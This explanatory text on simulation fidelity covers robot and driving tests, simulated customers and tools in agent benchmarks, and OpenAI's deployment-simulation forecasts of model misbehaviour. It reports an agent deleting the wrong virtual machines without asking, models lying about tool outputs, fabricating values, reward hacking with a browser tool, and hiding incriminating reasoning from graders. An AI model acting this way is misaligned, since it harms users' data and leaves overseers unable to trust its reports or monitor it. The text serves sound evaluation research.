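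$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five versions of a robot have these success rates:

| Version | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 30% |

A and B swap places, as do D and E, so four versions move by one rank and C doesn't move. The rank correlation is $1 - (6 \times 4)/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$, which is high. A developer who picks A because it ranks first in simulation gets the second-best robot in reality. But if a buyer requires a success rate of 80%, two versions pass in simulation and none passes in reality. A high correlation supports using a simulator to compare versions, but it does not show that any version is good enough to deploy.

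Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared navigation robots' simulated and real scores in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), using a correlation coefficient that measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation for success rates was only 0.18, so simulator results were a poor guide to which robot would do better in a real building.

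The main reason was that the simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, and the navigation software learned to use this to get round obstacles. A real robot that hits a wall usually stops. After Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator's settings, including the one that allowed sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings to improve the match, so the stronger test is whether the correlation stays high for new robots and buildings.

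### When a simpler simulator works better

Making a simulator's physics more realistic can make such problems worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2023), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues trained navigation software for walking robots in two kinds of simulation. The more detailed kind calculated the movement of the robot's legs and their contact with the ground. The simpler kind moved the robot's body directly at the speed and in the direction the software chose. Software trained in the simpler simulation did better when it controlled a real robot.

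Truong and colleagues give two reasons. Detailed physics takes longer to calculate, so the software gets less practice in the same amount of time. The detailed physics also contains errors that the software learns to depend on, much as Kadian's robots learned to slide along walls. The simpler simulation has no leg physics for the software to exploit. On a real walking robot, a separate controller can move the legs, so the navigation software needs to learn only where to go and how fast. Adding a simple model of the robot's movement, based on real measurements, could help further.

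This result is about training, and the best simulator for training may not be the best for testing. A simulation without legs can't show whether the robot will slip on a wet floor. The extra detail is useful for that question, provided someone has compared the simulated slipping with real slipping.

### What car companies do about the gap

Engineers in the industry also judge a simulator's fidelity by what it is used to test. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. Several described simulators that were good enough for some tests but not others. For example, a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route or controls its speed, but not for testing whether its cameras recognise a pedestrian. Shadows, reflections and the quirks of individual sensors are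 hard to reproduce, and perception errors affect how the car drives.

The companies therefore combine several kinds of test. Software simulation covers many scenarios, including dangerous ones. Tests with the real computer connected to a simulator can reveal hardware faults and delays, and tests on tracks and public roads add real sensors and weather. Teams don't follow a fixed order, and they return to simulation when the software changes. The interviewees knew of no established way to decide when scenarios are realistic enough. They also had no general remedy for failures that occur once and don't recur, which can occupy testers and suppliers for a long time.

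Song and colleagues found most of their interviewees through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests, so the study can't show how common these practices are. It also doesn't measure how often simulated results hold on the road.

One interviewee said that driving models change late in development. Engineers build a model on powerful computers and then have to fit it into a car, where memory and processing time are limited. They may quantise it, remove parts of the network, or train a smaller model to imitate it. The converted model can behave differently, so the companies test it in simulation again.

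Repeating the simulated tests may not be enough, because the simulator may be less accurate for the converted model than it was for the original. If quantisation makes the model more sensitive to glare, and the simulator has no glare, the simulated score will stay the same while the car drives worse in glare. The team therefore has to repeat at least some of the track tests with the version that will go into the car.

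## Simulated users and simulated tools

A test of a customer-service agent has to imitate a customer, who may be vague or impatient, and the company's computer systems, which the agent reads and changes. Developers usually have a second language model play the customer. They either write simple programs to answer the agent's tool calls or have another model make up the replies.

### One task and its stand-ins

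Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent is the system under test, and three stand-ins surround it:

- The customer is a language model, originally GPT-4, with written instructions that the agent can't see.
- The shop's computer system is a set of Python functions that read and change a database of invented customers, products and orders.
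- A checker decides whether the agent did the job. It compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for required information.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The instructions add that Davis is sad, in debt and very brief. A successful run goes like this:

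1. The model playing Davis asks for the return and the exchange together.
2. The agent calls a function to look up the order. The function returns the database entry, which gives the bottle's price as $54.04.
3. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent tells the customer that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. The model playing Davis chooses the return. The agent calls the return function, which changes the database.
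5. The model playing Davis ends the conversation. The checker confirms that the return is the only change and that both amounts appear in the agent's messages.

The checker is fast and consistent, but a pass does not prove that the agent behaved properly. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation and still pass. An agent can also pass by doing nothing if the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

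### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how well τ-bench's simulated customers predict results with people. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and first changed only the model that played the customer, on all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who saw that difference between two test reports could easily think the agent had improved.

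They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to play the customer. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. Seshadri and colleagues had sorted the 18 tasks into six difficulty levels, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The results for the US participants included:

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
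|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth-hardest level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The overall averages differed by less than five points, but the average gap within a difficulty level was 15.1 points. The simulated customers made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderate ones, and these errors partly cancelled in the overall averages.

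Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance ($0.8^5$) of failing it five times in a row, so a few of these tasks may have looked harder than they were. Luck is a weaker explanation for the gap on moderate tasks, since it could have either raised or lowered their measured success rate to 60%. Still, each difficulty level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could change that level's result a lot.

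The simulated customers also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between people and simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A single simulated score would not show this difference. Success varied less between countries, and those differences were not statistically significant.

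The simulated customers had conversations about as long as people's, but they asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. Habits like these might also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

The failures had different causes too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the most common cause was the customer. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's tool calls when the agent more urgently needs to cope with confused customers.

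### A second study, and a problem with both

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US residents to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated customers, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it usually did better when general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable model.

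Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. In their study, 29.0% of messages from real people had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer. One person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and a ZIP code, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and finished in three turns.

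But the agent succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. If a simulated customer doesn't mention the pet bed, the agent fails the task even though it made no mistake.

The study also found that participants often disagreed with τ-bench's checker. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Neither judgement is completely reliable, because the checker accepts only one outcome and a participant might not notice that the agent refunded the wrong card.

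The people in both studies played customers by following written instructions instead of trying to solve problems of their own. Real customers might cause fewer failures, since a participant can misread the description of a water bottle that its owner would recognize. They might also be angrier and less patient, because their own money is at stake. The studies show that simulated customers differ from people who play the same role, but don't measure the success rate of a deployed agent.

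### Why subtracting a fixed amount does not work

A developer cannot correct simulated scores by always subtracting the same number of points, because the error depends on the mix of easier and harder tasks. The US results from Seshadri and colleagues show this for two possible tests of the same agent with the same simulated customer. If half the tasks come from the hardest level and half from the fourth, the simulated score is 30% and the score with people is 34.9%, so the developer should add about five points. If three-quarters come from the fourth level and the rest from the hardest, the simulated score is 45% and the score with people is about 37%, so the developer should subtract about eight.

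Adjusting the simulated customer's behaviour can also improve the simulation in one respect and worsen it in another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the model to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. The simulation then matched Indian and Kenyan participants better, but matched Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English less well. Zhou and colleagues prompted the model for more human behaviour, such as revealing information gradually and showing frustration. On 50 tasks, the average gap in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

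Averaging several simulators does not remove an error they share. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with real survey results. The six models shared 58% of the error variance, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

Correcting the models' answers reduced their error when the correction came from the same question. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their answers for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. The study tested survey answers, not conversations with an agent, but its results suggest that a developer needs human data on very similar tasks to correct a simulated score.

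### What a clean tool leaves out

The simulated shop is also easier to deal with than a real one. τ-bench's functions return an error if the agent uses a payment method that is not on the customer's account, but they never fail by chance. In a real shop, several other things could go wrong with Mei Davis's return:

- Delay: the request times out although the shop has processed it, and the agent submits it again.
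- Partial failure: the shop marks the bottle as returned, but the refund does not go through.
- Stale data: the agent sees an old price and quotes the wrong saving.
- Changed interface: the shop has renamed one of the fields, so a call that worked in the test fails.
- Permissions: the agent's account can read orders but cannot issue refunds.

Some developers publish what their simulated tools omit. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office and web services, lists authentication and usage quotas among its omissions, and its version of Google Docs supports five of the 40 types of editing request. Its developers chose simulation because live services change between runs, which would make scores impossible to compare over time, but they matched only one simulated service, Google Calendar, to recordings of the live service.

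Another team, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured what happens when the tools are less tidy. They took 199 short tasks from existing benchmarks and added 22 types of disturbance, most of them based on bug reports from real agent software. They ran 21 models with these results:

| Disturbance | Examples | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors, rephrased requests | Under 5 points |
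| Extra tools | A second tool with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading labels | A name that makes the wrong tool sound cheaper or faster | About 40 points |
| Errors during use | Timeouts, rate limits, refused permission, changed parameters | About 30 points |

The models coped well with typing errors, which are easy to add to a test, and badly with problems that many tests omit. After an error, the agent had one chance to recover. One small model gave up in 47% of its failures and made a wrong call in almost all the others. Larger models were not reliably better. Errors during use lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29.3. Most of the models were small by current standards, but stronger ones may recover more often.

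*AgentRobustBench* made the first tool call fail every time, so the 30-point drop does not predict the drop in deployment. If only 2% of first calls failed, the same weakness would lower the score by about 0.6 points. But an agent that makes 50 calls, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, has a 64% chance of at least one failure.

The errors in this benchmark were also visible to the agent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared visible errors with silent ones, in which the tool reports success but returns no usable value. It measured how often agents stated a value that the tool had not returned. They did so in at most 1.2% of cases after a timeout or server error. When the tool hid the value because of missing permissions, the rate was 30% to 47%, depending on the agent's instructions. When the data had expired, it was 7% to 20%. A test with only visible errors would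 miss most of these fabrications.

### Tools played by a language model

Writing a program to simulate every tool takes time, so some developers have a language model generate the tool's replies instead. An early example was ToolEmu, which Yao and colleagues describe as a way to expose safety risks when agents use tools incorrectly. The tester describes a tool, and the model writes what the tool might return, so an agent can attempt a dangerous action without touching a real account. OpenAI has since built a tool simulator for coding agents.

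A language model simulating a tool can give a plausible reply that is wrong. It has to remember, for example, that the agent has already returned a bottle, and keep every later reply consistent with that. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models became less accurate at predicting a program's results as the number of connected changes grew.

*Gecko* (2026) tested whether replies from simulated tools are good enough for judging success. A language model judged whether an agent had completed its tasks in runs with real tools and in runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulated tools therefore made the agent look slightly worse.

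### Fitting simulators to real records

Records of real use can make simulated tools more accurate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office software Lark with 50 recordings of the real ones. Versions written from the documentation alone returned generic error messages, while those based on the tools' observed behaviour returned the specific error codes. The replies from the Versions based on observed behaviour also scored roughly three times as high on two measures of textual similarity to the real replies.

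Developers can also replay recorded tool outputs. In *Firefly* (2026), 78.9% of the replies the agent received were exact copies of real outputs. But recordings cannot cover everything an agent might ask, and they go out of date for tools that report changing data, such as the weather or stock prices.

For simulated customers, sounding realistic and following instructions tend to conflict. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a model on real users' messages and then rewarded it for doing both. A second program tried to distinguish the model's messages from real ones, and the team kept retraining that program so that the simulator could not rely on a single trick to fool it. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that were both natural and complete for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the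 best earlier simulator. More than half the conversations still failed the team's own standard.

Sounding human also doesn't guarantee the right success rate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, turned transcripts into instructions for how a simulated customer should behave, then compared the results with 483 of the human conversations from the study of 451 people. When the simulator replayed those customers, the gap in overall success rates changed as follows:

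| Model playing the customer | Gap without the added instructions | Gap with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points |

Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring agreement in outcomes directly, even for a simulator that scores well on realism.

### Which uses the evidence supports

These simulators are most useful for finding faults early. Seshadri and colleagues expected a participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so a single run of all 115 shop tasks with people would take about 18 hours. A developer who changes an agent every day can't wait that long, but can run simulated customers overnight.

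Finding a fault this way can be useful even if the simulation is crude. *VISTA* (2026) describes a simulated tool for rescheduling exams that returns a randomly chosen error, such as "not allowed" or "already started". In the same project's tests, an agent forgot the conversation after a failed tool call and greeted the customer again. The developer can trace and fix that fault without knowing how often real tools fail.

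Simulated customers also make it easy to repeat a task with different wording. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. The agent was inconsistent with one kind of customer, and it is unlikely to be more consistent with a wider range of people.

There is less evidence that simulated customers can rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks. But both human studies tested only one agent with people, so neither shows that the simulated rankings are right. Errors that affect two agents equally would cancel in a comparison, but an agent that handles long, polite messages well and short, vague ones badly would still rank too high.

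The evidence does not support using a simulated success rate as an estimate for real customers, or assuming that the rate applies equally to every customer group. A company that wants such an estimate needs conversations with its own customers, including those whose dialect or way of writing differs most from the simulator's. It also needs to compare its simulated tools with the accounts, permissions and errors the agent will encounter in use.

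## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A company with a chatbot already in use can test the next version on conversations people had with the current model, rather than on invented ones. It removes the current model's last reply from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often new models in ChatGPT would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. They could measure those rates, which outside researchers normally can't, because they work at OpenAI.

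### From old conversations to a forecast

The part of a recorded conversation that stays fixed is the *conversation prefix*. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a packing list, got one, and then asked about the weather in Oslo. The prefix is everything up to and including the question about Oslo, and the new model writes the answer. The method has five steps:

1. Sample: the developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and discards everything that came after them.
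2. Replay: the new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in software that imitates the live product.
3. Audit: an automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
4. Forecast: the developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a *grader*, a language model that labels replies. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast.
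5. Check: after release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model. The developer checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

Because the prefixes are a random sample, the flagged share estimates how often the misbehaviour will occur in ordinary use. A set of deliberately difficult prompts can't provide that estimate. Real messages also contain fewer cues that the model is being tested.

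### How OpenAI tested the method

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and API use, so the rates may not hold for those.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, and for those nine categories it also read the model's private reasoning.

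The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the forecasts, but those in the main analysis were not strictly made before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured deployment simulation.

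One rival method used OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covered nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

### Good at direction, no better than last time's rates

Across three releases, the rates in the nine shared categories changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted it in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they could not predict any change.

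The advantage is smaller without the 1.5-fold cut-off. Deployment simulation got 20 of the 27 changes right, and the challenging prompts got 16. A developer can't apply the cut-off before release, because nobody yet knows how large the changes will be.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that distinguishes common kinds from rare ones will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

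Williams and colleagues had predicted that deployment simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, and the results did not support this. Their test scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. Deployment simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ in a one-sided test). Common kinds of misbehaviour affect this average most, so a few categories largely decided the result:

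| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since the rate tripled and the old rate gave no sign of the increase. But the forecast for fabricated facts was less accurate than the old rate by about as much as this one was more accurate, and the miss on calculator hacking made the forecasts less accurate than the old rates on average.

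Deployment simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that the replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change. A developer could reasonably keep the old rates as the default estimate and investigate when the simulation forecasts a large change, since the old rates cannot predict one.

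The forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the challenging prompts were in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its post about the study, that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

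### Two errors behind one forecast

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the live product. After release, the developer can separate these errors by also replaying the new model on prefixes from its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}}=\frac{\text{new model on old prefixes}}{\text{new model on new prefixes}}\times\frac{\text{new model on new prefixes}}{\text{actual}}$$

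Each term is a rate of misbehaviour, and all but the actual rate come from the replay. The first factor measures the effect of the change in prefixes. The second measures the effect of the replay environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same on both sides.

Suppose a chatbot invents flight times when its search tool fails, and does so in 20 of every 100,000 replies after release. Two things are wrong with the forecast:

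- People asked the old model about flights twice as often as they ask the new one.
- The search tool fails half as often in the replay as it does in the live product.

Replaying the new model on new prefixes gives a rate of 10, because the tool fails too rarely. Replaying it on old prefixes gives 20, because those prefixes contain twice as many questions about flights. The factors are $20/10 = 2$ and $10/20 = 0.5$, and their product is 1. The forecast is exactly right because the two errors cancel, which is also why the braking simulator with no delay was right at 20 m/s.

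If engineers repair the simulated search tool, the second factor becomes 1 and the forecast rises to 40, twice the real rate. A developer who judged the replay only by its forecasts would think the repair had made the replay worse.

The developer can't calculate the first factor before release, because there are no new prefixes yet. But it can estimate the second by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the old model's real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

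OpenAI now also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of the old model's real rate. If the replay halves both models' rates, a real rise from 20 to 30 appears as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still 50%. This comparison works only if the replay affects both models equally. It would fail if the new model searched the web more often and so depended more on the faulty tool.

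The same report shows that a developer can easily become unable to carry out the fifth step. OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it could not fairly check its forecasts for that model. It said it would prioritize such checks in future.

### The worst miss: calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as *reward hacking*, behaviour that is rewarded in training without doing what the developer wanted.

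Calculator hacking was both the method's best discovery and its worst forecast. Williams and colleagues found it when they ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have revealed it before the real release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit retrospectively.

They forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so they had predicted a drop of about 85%, but the rate more than tripled.

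Changes in usage can't explain most of this gap. Williams and colleagues calculated that with a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. So even on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay could have produced at most about four cases per 100,000 ($1.7 \times 2.5$), compared with 35.2 in use. Since the model and the kind of conversation were the same, the replay itself is probably the main cause of the remaining difference.

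Williams and colleagues think the main fault was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the live product's. They have since fixed this. They do not show which difference suppressed calculator hacking. An error in the software is easier to fix than a change in what people ask, but a developer who sees a low forecast can't tell whether the behaviour is rare or the replay has suppressed it. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.6. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in that model's simulation, though it had improved the replay by then.

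Changes in usage still matter for the smaller errors. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation came from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments, so not all of it reflects changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

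### Agents that change things outside the conversation

A chat reply often depends only on the text before it, but a coding agent's next step also depends on external state. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something that later calls read. By the time of the replay, the project's files may have changed and a server it used may be gone. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

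OpenAI therefore has another language model make up the tools' replies, as in ToolEmu. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original run: if the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. This also reproduces real timeouts and connection failures, which often trigger misbehaviour.
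- The code: a copy of the project as it was at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there if they need nothing from outside.
- Past examples: a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other conversations.
- Read-only access: the simulator can look things up in network services but can't change them.

To measure realism, they showed another language model, the *discriminator*, the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid seemed to help by itself.

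### Why fooling a discriminator is not enough

A simulated run can look real to a discriminator and still misrepresent what the agent's actions would have done, which is what a safety forecast depends on. Suppose an agent deletes what looks like a folder of old logs but in the real system is a link to a colleague's archive. The real command would wipe the archive and return a blank line. The simulator, which has no record of the link, would also return a blank line. No discriminator could tell the two replies apart, and a grader reading the simulated run would see a routine clean-up.

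While monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI found a real case in which the consequences depended on external state. A user told the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. To reproduce this properly, a simulator would need a record of which machines existed and what was on them.

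The score also depends on the discriminator. Williams and colleagues used one based on GPT-5.4 and refined both its instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. In tests for the next release, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, the simulated run won only 42% of the time. The agent had changed too, so the drop does not prove that the newer discriminator was better at spotting simulated tools. A discriminator might also detect a difference in the two agents' habits unrelated to the tools.

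Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a stronger test. When OpenAI replayed its internal coding tasks through GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use. Both checks used internal tasks, and the company warns that outside users may give the agent different work.

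The recorded run helps least when the new model does something the old one did not, which is the behaviour a developer most needs to find before release. If the old agent only read a database and the new one tries to change it, the recording contains no reply to copy.

### What the graders can hide

Every rate in the study is based on what a grader flagged. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any error that affects both rates equally. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the replay and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

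False alarms matter because most of these behaviours are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for extremism (4.6) or self-harm (3.7) in GPT-5.4.

Errors may also affect one model more than another. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

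Graders that look for deception often infer a model's intent from its written reasoning, but that reasoning may become a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, but if the graders relied on its reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to what Astra left out.

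### One reply at a time

Deployment simulation tests a single reply from the new model, or a single turn for a coding agent. Any earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model. Suppose a new model flatters people slightly more in every message, until someone comes to depend on it. The replay would show one slightly flattering reply after nine sensible ones from the old model, and the grader might not flag it.

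For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of emotional reliance, the category for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence, was about a third of the actual rate (10.6 per 100,000 against 32.1). A gradual build-up of reliance could explain the error, but so could the general fault in the replay software. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Simulating several turns also requires someone or something to write the user's next message, which brings back the problems of simulated customers.

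Old prefixes also can't show what people will do with a new feature. If the new model can make phone calls, no earlier conversation contains a request to make one. A sample of any practical size will also miss very rare failures.

### A version for outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too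 unreliable to settle a close comparison.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

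Replaying WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use, although people wrote the messages more than a year before the model existed. Old conversations can therefore expose a new model's faults. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, also says the service used to collect the conversations attracted mostly software developers and others in information technology.

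The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these categories about 37 times those in the others, but they also report an average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behaviour. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high, or both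 tests may mostly measure common faults such as overconfidence.

An OpenAI model may also judge other OpenAI models leniently. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too. Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat forecasts with real rates only for OpenAI's models, so another company would have to repeat the comparison with its own private data before outsiders could rely on WildChat to estimate its models' rates.

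## When a model can tell that it is being tested

Using real conversations in a test also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer learns nothing more about its behaviour in use by running more tests that it recognises.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

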